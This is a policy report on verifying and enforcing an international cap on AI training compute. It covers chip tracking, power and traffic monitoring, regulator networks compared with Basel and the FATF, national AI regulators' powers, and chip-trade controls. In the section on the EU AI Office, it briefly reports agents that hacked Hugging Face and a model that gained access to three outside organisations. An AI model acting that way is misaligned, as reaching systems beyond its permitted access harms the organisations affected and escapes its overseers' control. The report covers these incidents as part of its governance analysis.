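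Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think verifiers could follow new chips under almost any cap. By their count, fewer than 20 factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each chip from production through packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments that control chip exports already do some of this work. They can ask a foreign buyer for a video tour of its data centre or compare the buyer's stated use of the chips with its line of business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours as relatively established, and proposes using export controls as a trial for the checks that a later treaty would need.

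Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring of declared chips to keep working under a lower cap. Inspectors would have access to every chip and, as a last resort, could have the building's power cut and confirm that it stayed off.

Finding hidden chips is the first check to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have been traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Three percent of that million would be enough for the 10^26 run.

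Even knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to tell where it is or who is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that Epoch AI's public database of data centres covered 13 American sites at launch, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent, with a possible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database includes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates to have 170 megawatts of computing equipment and computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's 2022 chips. Epoch AI made these estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and data on the chips, without any right to enter the site.

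Analysts recognise data centres from above mainly by their cooling. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. A one-megawatt site, however, can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels.

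The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one open-source image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but some large sites are also hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. It is also hard to tell from satellite images whether a building is full of AI chips or used for data storage. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they prefer tracking the chips themselves.

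If a state deliberately hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. That range includes sites big enough to break the 10^26 cap. Outside observation is a good way to check a cooperative country's declaration, but it can't rule out cheating by a determined state, even under a high cap.

The host state has better information than any outsider. Its electricity companies would notice a new customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power around the clock. Its planning offices hold building permits. Scher and Thiergart add that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, and a government could keep track of where they work. But the host government might itself be cheating. Foreign inspectors would then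 need the right to visit undeclared sites, and tips about which ones to visit, as the IAEA's inspectors do.

### Counting chips at declared sites

Verifiers have an easier task at declared sites because the state has told them where to go. Each chip has a unique identifier, so inspectors can begin by checking a random sample against the operator's register. Suppose a site declares 29,000 chips and has moved 290 of them, enough to break a 10^24 cap, to another building. If inspectors asked to see 300 chips picked at random from the register, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300).

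Between inspectors' visits, cameras and guarded exits could show whether anyone moved chips, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do for uranium. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspectors could start a register and verify chip counts within a year, and that joint monitoring of the exits would take less than two years to set up. These methods need little new technology, but inspectors would need extensive access to the sites.

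Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from a chip less than 500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the location to a region, which may be enough to show that a chip hasn't left the country. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure version would take two to four years to develop. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In its March 2026 *Summary* of the 2024 report, MIRI wrote that present chip security could not stop a well-resourced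 attacker from stealing such a key.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Researchers propose compute accounting as a way to learn what the counted chips are computing. The operator records what its chips did, and verifiers confirm as much of the record as they can, then check that the compute left unexplained is too small for a violation.

Lower caps are harder to verify. A site with 100,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Verifiers have to account for at least 71 percent of that capacity to rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, and 99.7 percent to rule out one of 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a lower cap doesn't weaken the monitoring of declared chips therefore seems too optimistic for any method with a margin of error. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they doubt that sensors would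 reveal much smaller ones.

Power use is one source of evidence that a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls in a regular beat. Inference, or running a finished model for users, has no steady beat because the mix of requests keeps changing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote software that tracks the training beat as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. At that rate, continuous monitoring of one site would produce about three false alarms a day. A stricter day-long procedure, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, still caught 87 percent of runs under the most effective disguise they found.

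All these readings came from a computer model of a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports real measurements, but from a single chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power cable, recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, and built a monitor that flagged anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring every chip at a 29,000-chip site would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour.

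Kimpson also found that a corrupt reference recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault. Someone the other side trusts would have to be present when the operator made the recording, and perhaps test the monitor afterwards with a known training run. Automatic sensors can therefore reduce the number of inspectors at a site, but can't replace them entirely.

Verifiers could also monitor the data going in and out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of traffic. The hash changes if anybody alters the data, but doesn't reveal its contents. The verifier keeps the hashes and picks some at random, and the operator, who keeps the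 data, has to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator can see everything the verifier receives, and neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Two rivals could therefore use it without a third party. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device would catch a forbidden model only when the model's results left the building. The design also depends on inspectors confirming that there are no other connections.

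Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder approach that prevents large training runs instead of detecting them. Chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, but a small group of chips serving customers needs to send out only a little text. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside it. Inspectors would check the wiring and watch it by camera, without seeing any code. This could work with existing technology, but it would hamper permitted uses that need more data, such as generating video, and new training methods might get around it.

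### Rerunning the work, and trusting the chips

The most direct check is to rerun parts of the training. An operator could save the weights at intervals, and a verifier could choose some intervals at random, rerun them and compare the results. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a short stretch is reproducible, apart from rounding differences, if the verifier knows the starting weights and the data the model saw next. Repeating a whole run from the beginning would not confirm it, because two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights.

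This would expose the developer's weights, code and data. To protect them, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The operator would first send hashes of its work, then the work itself. Computers at the site would rerun the work and check that it matched the hashes, and only the result of that check would leave the site. The parties would have to agree where to build the site and who should guard it. An international body could run it, but so could two states that watched each other's guards. Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is now building a pilot rack for rerunning work.

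The chips themselves might provide the evidence. Some already have confidential computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, without the program's author or the data's owner seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test models without exposing them. Baker and colleagues write that such features could give the fullest view of what a chip is doing, once they are secure enough.

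New security features in chips would take years to spread, because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and then replace much of the existing stock. Countries might also not trust these features. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to rely on Nvidia's account of its chips, and the United States on Huawei's. Harack and colleagues expect that separate devices attached to the network could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work, because these devices can be simpler and both sides can help make them.

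Some on-chip designs would also let a regulator switch a chip off by refusing to renew its licence. Whoever issued the licences could then detect violations, judge them and punish them, which is more power than most inspectorates have had. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so within five years if they made a serious effort. Most of the devices needed are still designs, simulations or pilots. Lucid Computing, a start-up in the same field as Amodo, has a government-funded team that attacks the verification tools on its test racks and publishes the failures. Scher and Thiergart argue that a country which let inspectors examine its machines and read some of its code could give convincing assurances much sooner than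 one that waited for secure devices. But inspections would also expose sensitive information, the same problem that made the Soviet Union and Iraq wary of inspectors.

### What a training cap misses

A fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. If each year's improvements halve the computing power needed for a given ability, the 29,000-chip project described above would need about 7,000 chips after two years, putting it below the 10-megawatt line, and 290 chips in less than seven years. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Each time negotiators lowered the cap to keep up, the rules would cover more sites, including smaller ones.

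Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. They think its role is to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new abilities and have time to prepare defences before many others can reproduce them. Rules on chip production or research could extend that time, at a high cost.

Developers also do more of their computing after pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text. They train the model further by rewarding good answers, and they let the finished model spend longer on each problem. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from these later stages. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examined sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, which 29 chips could reach in 100 days by the arithmetic above. Further training also involves generating many trial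 answers, the same operation as serving customers, so monitors may find it harder to tell training from inference.

A cap on training doesn't stop a company from using its existing models to do AI research on a vast scale. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might check whether the model doing a company's internal research has passed certain tests. Verifiers would need access to the chips or the network to identify the running model and connect it to the test results, which they couldn't do with a power meter on the building.

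Finally, a developer might spread a run over several data centres. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will soon reduce efficiency only slightly. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could then perform the 10^26 run, each drawing about 5 megawatts, so verifiers would have to cover much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The top of the first range is close to the number of sites the IAEA visited in 2024, about 1,300. Most of the smaller data centres probably contain no AI chips, but verifiers would have to confirm that.

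### Who could carry out each check

These studies mostly leave open who should do the checking. Baker and colleagues write that the verifier could be a government or a third party, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. From outside, a rival state can do little beyond finding large sites and gathering intelligence. Inside, either reciprocal inspectors or an international body could carry out nearly all the checks, so the methods don't require a central authority. As with nuclear safeguards, the case for an international body would grow with the number of countries and sites.

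The table assumes the host admits whichever inspectors the agreement provides for. A "yes" for the host state means only that it could do the job, and its rivals might still not believe the result.

| Check | Rival state, from outside | Host state | Reciprocal inspectors | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sites above about 10 MW | Mostly, by satellite | Yes | Yes, if they may visit undeclared sites | Yes, with commercial images and visits |
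| Finding smaller hidden sites | Sometimes, through intelligence | Yes, if it wants to | Only with tips and a right of entry | Only with tips and a right of entry |
| Following new chips from the factory | Only chips that its own or allied firms make | Yes, for chips made or imported there | Yes | Yes, with one register for all members |
| Counting chips and watching them by camera | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
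| Locating chips by signal delay | Yes, if the host lets the chips answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring power at a declared site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording network traffic or limiting links between chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading reports from on-chip mechanisms | Only if it trusts the chips and the host lets them report | Yes | Yes, if both sides trust the chips | Yes, if members trust the chips |
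| Rerunning declared work | No | Yes | Yes, in a jointly guarded data centre | Yes, in a neutral data centre |
| Interviewing staff | Only defectors and whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

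## Could a network of national regulators replace an international inspectorate?

A government can check almost everything about a compute cap on its own territory. Its officials can enter a data centre, demand a developer's records and prosecute anyone who falsifies them, all without another state's permission. If every government with large AI developers did this and told the others what it found, foreign inspectors might be unnecessary.

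Such a network, known as a transgovernmental network, consists of national agencies that usually cooperate under a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement without the legal force of a treaty. They exchange information, agree on common standards and sometimes review one another's work. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, argues that these networks work because they combine soft power between members with hard power at home. Members can only persuade one another, but each can enforce rules in its own country. For example, a bank supervisor who is persuaded to adopt a new rule at an international meeting can then impose it on banks at home.

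The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has used this method since the early 1980s. It signed memoranda with foreign regulators and trained hundreds of their staff each year. If a foreign agency lacked the legal power to do its part, the Commission generally asked it to get that power from its legislature. Kal Raustiala studied securities, competition and environmental regulators and found that networks spread rules from strong regulators to weaker ones and help weaker states meet their international obligations. An AI network could similarly help a country that is willing to supervise its developers but lacks the laws or experts to do so.

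Raustiala expected networks of regulators to complement treaties. Slaughter goes further and thinks governments that built them deliberately could create a "genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions". Slaughter admits to generalising from clusters of examples and leaves other researchers to test the claims on specific networks. One example, competition law, shows why networks appeal to the United States, which preferred one to a treaty because it disagreed with important trading partners and had much to lose in a multilateral negotiation. It takes a similar position on AI today, rejecting global governance while its own testing centre belongs to an international network.

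Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, summarised the main objection in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the law blog Opinio Juris. National regulators answer to ministers, legislators and courts at home, so they defend domestic interests abroad. Most standards burden some countries more than others, and regulators can't compensate those countries. A bank supervisor, for example, has no authority to offer a lower tariff in return. The regulators therefore weaken the standard, or the network's most powerful members impose their own. Afterwards, companies press their own regulators to relax the rules, and since the network can neither monitor nor punish its members, the standard gradually breaks down. Verdier found that networks had done well where interests converged, for example in joint fraud investigations and in reducing delays when several countries review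 the same merger.

In *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the same blog, David Zaring replied that Verdier was comparing networks with an ideal, when treaties and courts also fail. He argued that the United Nations has often been inactive because it tries to include everybody. He also defended coordination as an achievement in itself, which specialists may be better than diplomats at spotting.

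Both could be right about AI. Agreeing on safety tests is close to the coordination game described earlier, so a network suits it. A compute cap raises the two problems that Verdier thinks networks handle badly. Its level would favour either the leading country or those behind it, and each government would be tempted to let its own companies exceed it. An AI regulator also couldn't offer China access to American chips in return for a lower cap unless it controlled the export licences.

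### Bank capital and peer review

Central bankers from ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, and it has tried since then to limit powerful companies without a treaty. Its members agree on how much capital banks must hold, then write those requirements into their national rules. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Bankers usually want to hold less of it because it costs more than borrowing, and a government that lets them do so gives them an advantage over foreign rivals.

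The first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A bank needed €8 million for a €100 million loan with a weight of 100 percent. Verdier accepts that the accord raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. But banks then obtained looser treatment from their national regulators, and the committee could do little about it. A 2004 revision let large banks estimate risks with their own models, subject to approval by the home regulator. If a model gave the same loan a weight of 40 percent, the bank needed only €3.2 million.

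A banking crisis began three years later. Zaring, who defends networks, concedes that the Basel Committee was almost silent during it and that the G20 coordinated most of the response. The G20's leaders wanted stricter rules, and the Basel Committee wrote them. The largest banks' core capital rose from about 7 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 percent a decade later. This substantial change happened without a central enforcer, at a time when governments had just paid to rescue their banks and feared having to do so again.

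In 2012 the committee also began to review its members' rules. Officials from other countries compare them with the agreed text and publish a grade. In December 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because it had exempted banks from holding capital against one kind of loss on derivative contracts with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption and suffered no penalty. In the United States, regulators proposed in 2023 to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 percent under the final part of the post-crisis rules. The banks campaigned against the plan, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision proposed about 9 percent instead.

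Even where the rules matched, banks measured risk differently. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and found that differences between their models could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent up or down by as much as two percentage points. National regulators enforcing a compute cap would face a similar problem in deciding which operations to count. Each would have an incentive to choose the method that favored its own country's developers, and reviewers who read only the written rules would miss that choice.

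The committee's success with banks did not extend to the rest of finance. Verdier (2013) points out that detailed rules on bank capital existed for years while progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies was negligible.

### A blacklist that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also lacks a treaty, but governments have more reason to fear its reviews. The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its mandate grew to include terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to know who their customers are. Its members include the United States, China and India, and regional bodies extend its reviews to about 200 countries and territories.

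In a mutual evaluation, experts from several other countries examine a government's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question officials and bankers. They grade compliance with each recommendation and judge whether the system works in practice, for instance whether prosecutors win convictions. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve before the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The FATF also keeps a shorter blacklist, which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and calls on other countries to apply extra checks or restrictions to those on it.

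Listing seems to change policy. Julia Morse, a political scientist who studied the lists from 2010 onwards, found that listed countries passed the required laws against terrorist financing sooner than comparable countries that weren't listed, though passing a law is easier than stopping money laundering. Morse attributes much of the effect to banks. A bank in New York or London that deals with a listed country has to make more checks and runs a greater risk of fines, so it may charge more, delay payments or withdraw. Banks in the listed country then lobby their own government to comply. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, although some other studies have found little effect.

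The Basel Committee publishes grades too, so publicity can't explain the difference. Foreign banks had legal and commercial reasons to act on the FATF's findings, but when the Basel Committee criticised the EU, hardly anybody outside the committee had to act. The countries on the FATF's lists also depended on New York and London more than the reverse. Verdier notes that powerful countries used coercion, through bodies such as the FATF, in efforts to make offshore financial centres cooperate.

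The FATF has much less leverage over powerful countries. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to record who really owns American companies, but the FATF did not put the country on a list. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, members suspended Russia from the organisation, but through 2025 they did not blacklist it, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The FATF makes decisions by consensus, and several members had close ties with Moscow.

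Chip makers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could take the place of the banks in a network for AI. They could refuse to supply a country whose regulator let developers ignore a cap, much as members of export-control groups already coordinate which goods to withhold. This might work well against a small country with data centres full of imported chips, but it would work poorly against the United States, where most of those suppliers are based, and it would give China more reason to make its own chips.

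### The network of AI institutes

Governments already have a network for advanced AI, but it has a narrower task. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China isn't a member, so only one of the two leading AI countries takes part.

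The network's new name reflects its work on evaluation. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records that by February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should have clear objectives, publish methods that others can repeat, and report their uncertainty. They hadn't settled how much evaluators should reveal, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help others reproduce it. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

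The members have also run tests together. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, to see how differences in their methods affected the results. Anybody could download that model, so the exercise didn't show whether one government would give another access to a developer's secrets. Pairs of members are now working more closely. Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, in October 2026 (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026). Britain and Canada agreed the same month to share information on the risks of frontier models and to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

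None of this involves inspecting a data centre. An evaluator who sends questions to a model learns what it can do, but not how many chips trained it. The network's members know how to measure models, but a compute cap would need people who can count hardware and audit records. Verdier's point about domestic interests also applies. In February 2026, the American standards agency that houses the US testing centre wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

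China would not have to join this network to cooperate with it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends that each country improve safety for its own reasons and compare methods with the other, because binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Officials who discuss a risk in detail can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it, so these talks could reduce each side's suspicion that the other has no safeguards. They wouldn't reveal whether a particular data centre was running a forbidden project, and Sheehan doesn't suggest that they would.

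### Who can make a developer answer questions

A network can pass on only what its members are able to find out at home, and their powers over AI developers differ greatly.

Of the regulators that could form such a network, the European Union's AI Office has the most power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains these powers article by article. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU can restrict access to its market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers must document how much compute they used in training, so the AI Office could ask a company whether it had broken a compute cap. But these powers don't include a right to enter an American data centre and check the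 answer.

The EU AI Office's first cases have tested how far its authority extends. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials asked OpenAI about the agents that had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. They did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties mostly apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer that kept its most dangerous system for internal use might avoid them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament,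 complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog.

The EU also offers a small comparison of central and networked enforcement. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on particular high-risk uses. The office sent its requests three weeks after gaining its powers, although its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told Brussels which national authority would be their single point of contact, a step due the previous August. The two jobs differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the national delays occurred even though the member states share a court and binding law.

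The United States has no comparable federal regulator. Its testing centre was founded as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre still had no basis in law in June 2026, when a House committee approved a bill to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In August the government completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

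The White House has been intervening informally. It gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which in their view would formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISSI limit either the growth of models' capabilities or the inputs to their development. Compute is one such input, so the United States could in principle cap it at home without a treaty. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the bill had one Republican sponsor.

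State laws fill part of the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires reports of serious incidents and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure and penalties, and neither provides for officials to count chips.

China regulates its developers more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory model registration and testing that the government has built over four years. It began as a way to control online information, but officials have since added rules for AI companions and some safeguards for agents. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, companies must explain their algorithms and training data to inspectors who ask. But those rules exempt developers that don't offer a service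 to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a secret training run.

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced evaluators of frontier models, but it has no legal power to compel developers to cooperate.

| Authority | What it can do in late 2026 | What it would lack for checking a cap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents and model access, order changes, fine | A right to enter data centres, most of them outside the EU |
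| California | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek penalties | Independent checks on compute use |
| US federal testing centre | Test models by agreement | Any power of its own to compel |
| China's internet regulator | Require registration, testing and explanations for public services | Coverage of models not offered to the public |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement | Any power to compel |

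### When the government itself may be cheating

Legislators could fill most of these gaps. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four would require an authority's approval before training, and two would make cloud companies check who their customers are. A national regulator could do all of this under domestic law. It could probably also catch a company hiding a large training run from its own government by comparing electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud records, and by interviewing staff under whistleblower protections.

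Other governments would still have to believe it. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and then the rival's regulator reports that everything is in order. Let h be the chance that this regulator would have reported a violation if there had been one, and assume it never raises a false alarm. The probability that the rival is complying is now

1/(2 − h).

If h is 0.9, a clean report makes a state 91 percent sure of its partner. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure, and an h of 0.5 is just high enough for that. For a violation by a rogue company, h might well be higher. For a run that the government itself had ordered or quietly approved, h would be close to zero, and a clean report would leave the odds almost unchanged.

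Neither of the two regulators that matter most looks independent. China's internet regulator answers to a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. The head of the American centre resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to another outlet's report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then it also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

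The White House may have wanted closer control of the centre because it took AI risk seriously, and direct access to the president's staff could make the centre more effective at home. But foreign governments would have less reason to trust the centre's findings, and they would lose a source of evidence if it stopped publishing.

A government that doesn't want its regulator to investigate can quietly prevent it by cutting its budget, leaving posts empty or declining to ask for a warrant. The regulator can then truthfully tell the network that it has found no violations, and to other governments this may look just like compliance. A government can also obstruct an international inspectorate, as North Korea and Iran have done, but it has to turn inspectors away, and other governments learn of the refusal.

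The FATF's method offers a partial remedy, because its evaluators ask whether the authorities actually use their powers. Reviewers of an AI regulator could ask how many data centres it had visited, how many chips it had counted, and whether its totals matched manufacturers' sales records. They would learn more if they could choose some of the sites and join the inspections. But American officials would then be entering Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials American ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union needed treaties to arrange reciprocal inspections of that kind. Allies have less to fear from one another's officials, so a network among them could gradually introduce joint inspections.

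## Can control over the chip trade enforce a compute limit?

Control over the chip trade might make it possible to penalize a foreign government for breaking a compute cap. Regulators in a network can share findings and persuade one another, but they can't impose such a penalty. Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips, and a handful of firms, mostly in countries allied with the United States, do the hardest steps in making them. Those firms' governments could supply chips to members of an agreement and refuse everyone else, without setting up an international body.

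### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, has no factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon. For the finest patterns, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024, at roughly $200 million each.

The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make. TSMC mounts the processor and memory together, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other firm does this at a comparable scale or with as few defects.

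| Step | Who performs it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all between them, with SK Hynix above half in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Most |

The United States has more power over this chain than the table shows. Its foreign direct product rule requires foreign companies to get an American licence to sell certain goods made with American software or equipment, which TSMC and Samsung both use. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security widened the rule's reach with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

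### Tracking chips and refusing supply

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. Exporting governments would also normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement. Any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making advanced chips, and equipment makers would refuse to sell to it. If all that failed, the governments could halt production, because there are so few factories.

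Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar system, with a worldwide registry of chips and quotas on how many each factory may make. They also propose that an expert panel lower the compute cap when testers find a model that matches an earlier one's scores with less computing power.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which supplies equipment and specialised chemicals, could run most of the controls on the chip trade together. They would need a shared register but not a central authority.

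Refusing to supply chips punishes a country slowly, because it can still use the chips it already owns. If China's roughly 1.1 million frontier AI chips were each as fast as the 2022 generation, together they could perform about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, enough for 39 runs at a cap of 10^26. If the rest of the world doubled its computing power every year after a cutoff while China's stayed the same, China's share would take three years to fall from 5.5 percent to 0.7 percent, and a forbidden run would finish long before then.

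Controls on the chip trade are therefore much better at keeping outsiders from getting what they need to break a compute cap than at stopping a large country that already has it. Rented computing is the exception, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes.

### What the Montreal Protocol did with trade

The best-known treaty that uses trade in this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs, benefited from the protection that other countries were paying for, and taken their customers.

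The treaty's negotiators made this unattractive. According to UNEP's *Article 4*, which reproduces the rules on trade with non-parties, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from outsiders from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from outsiders. They agreed to discourage exports of CFC-making technology and to stop subsidising them.

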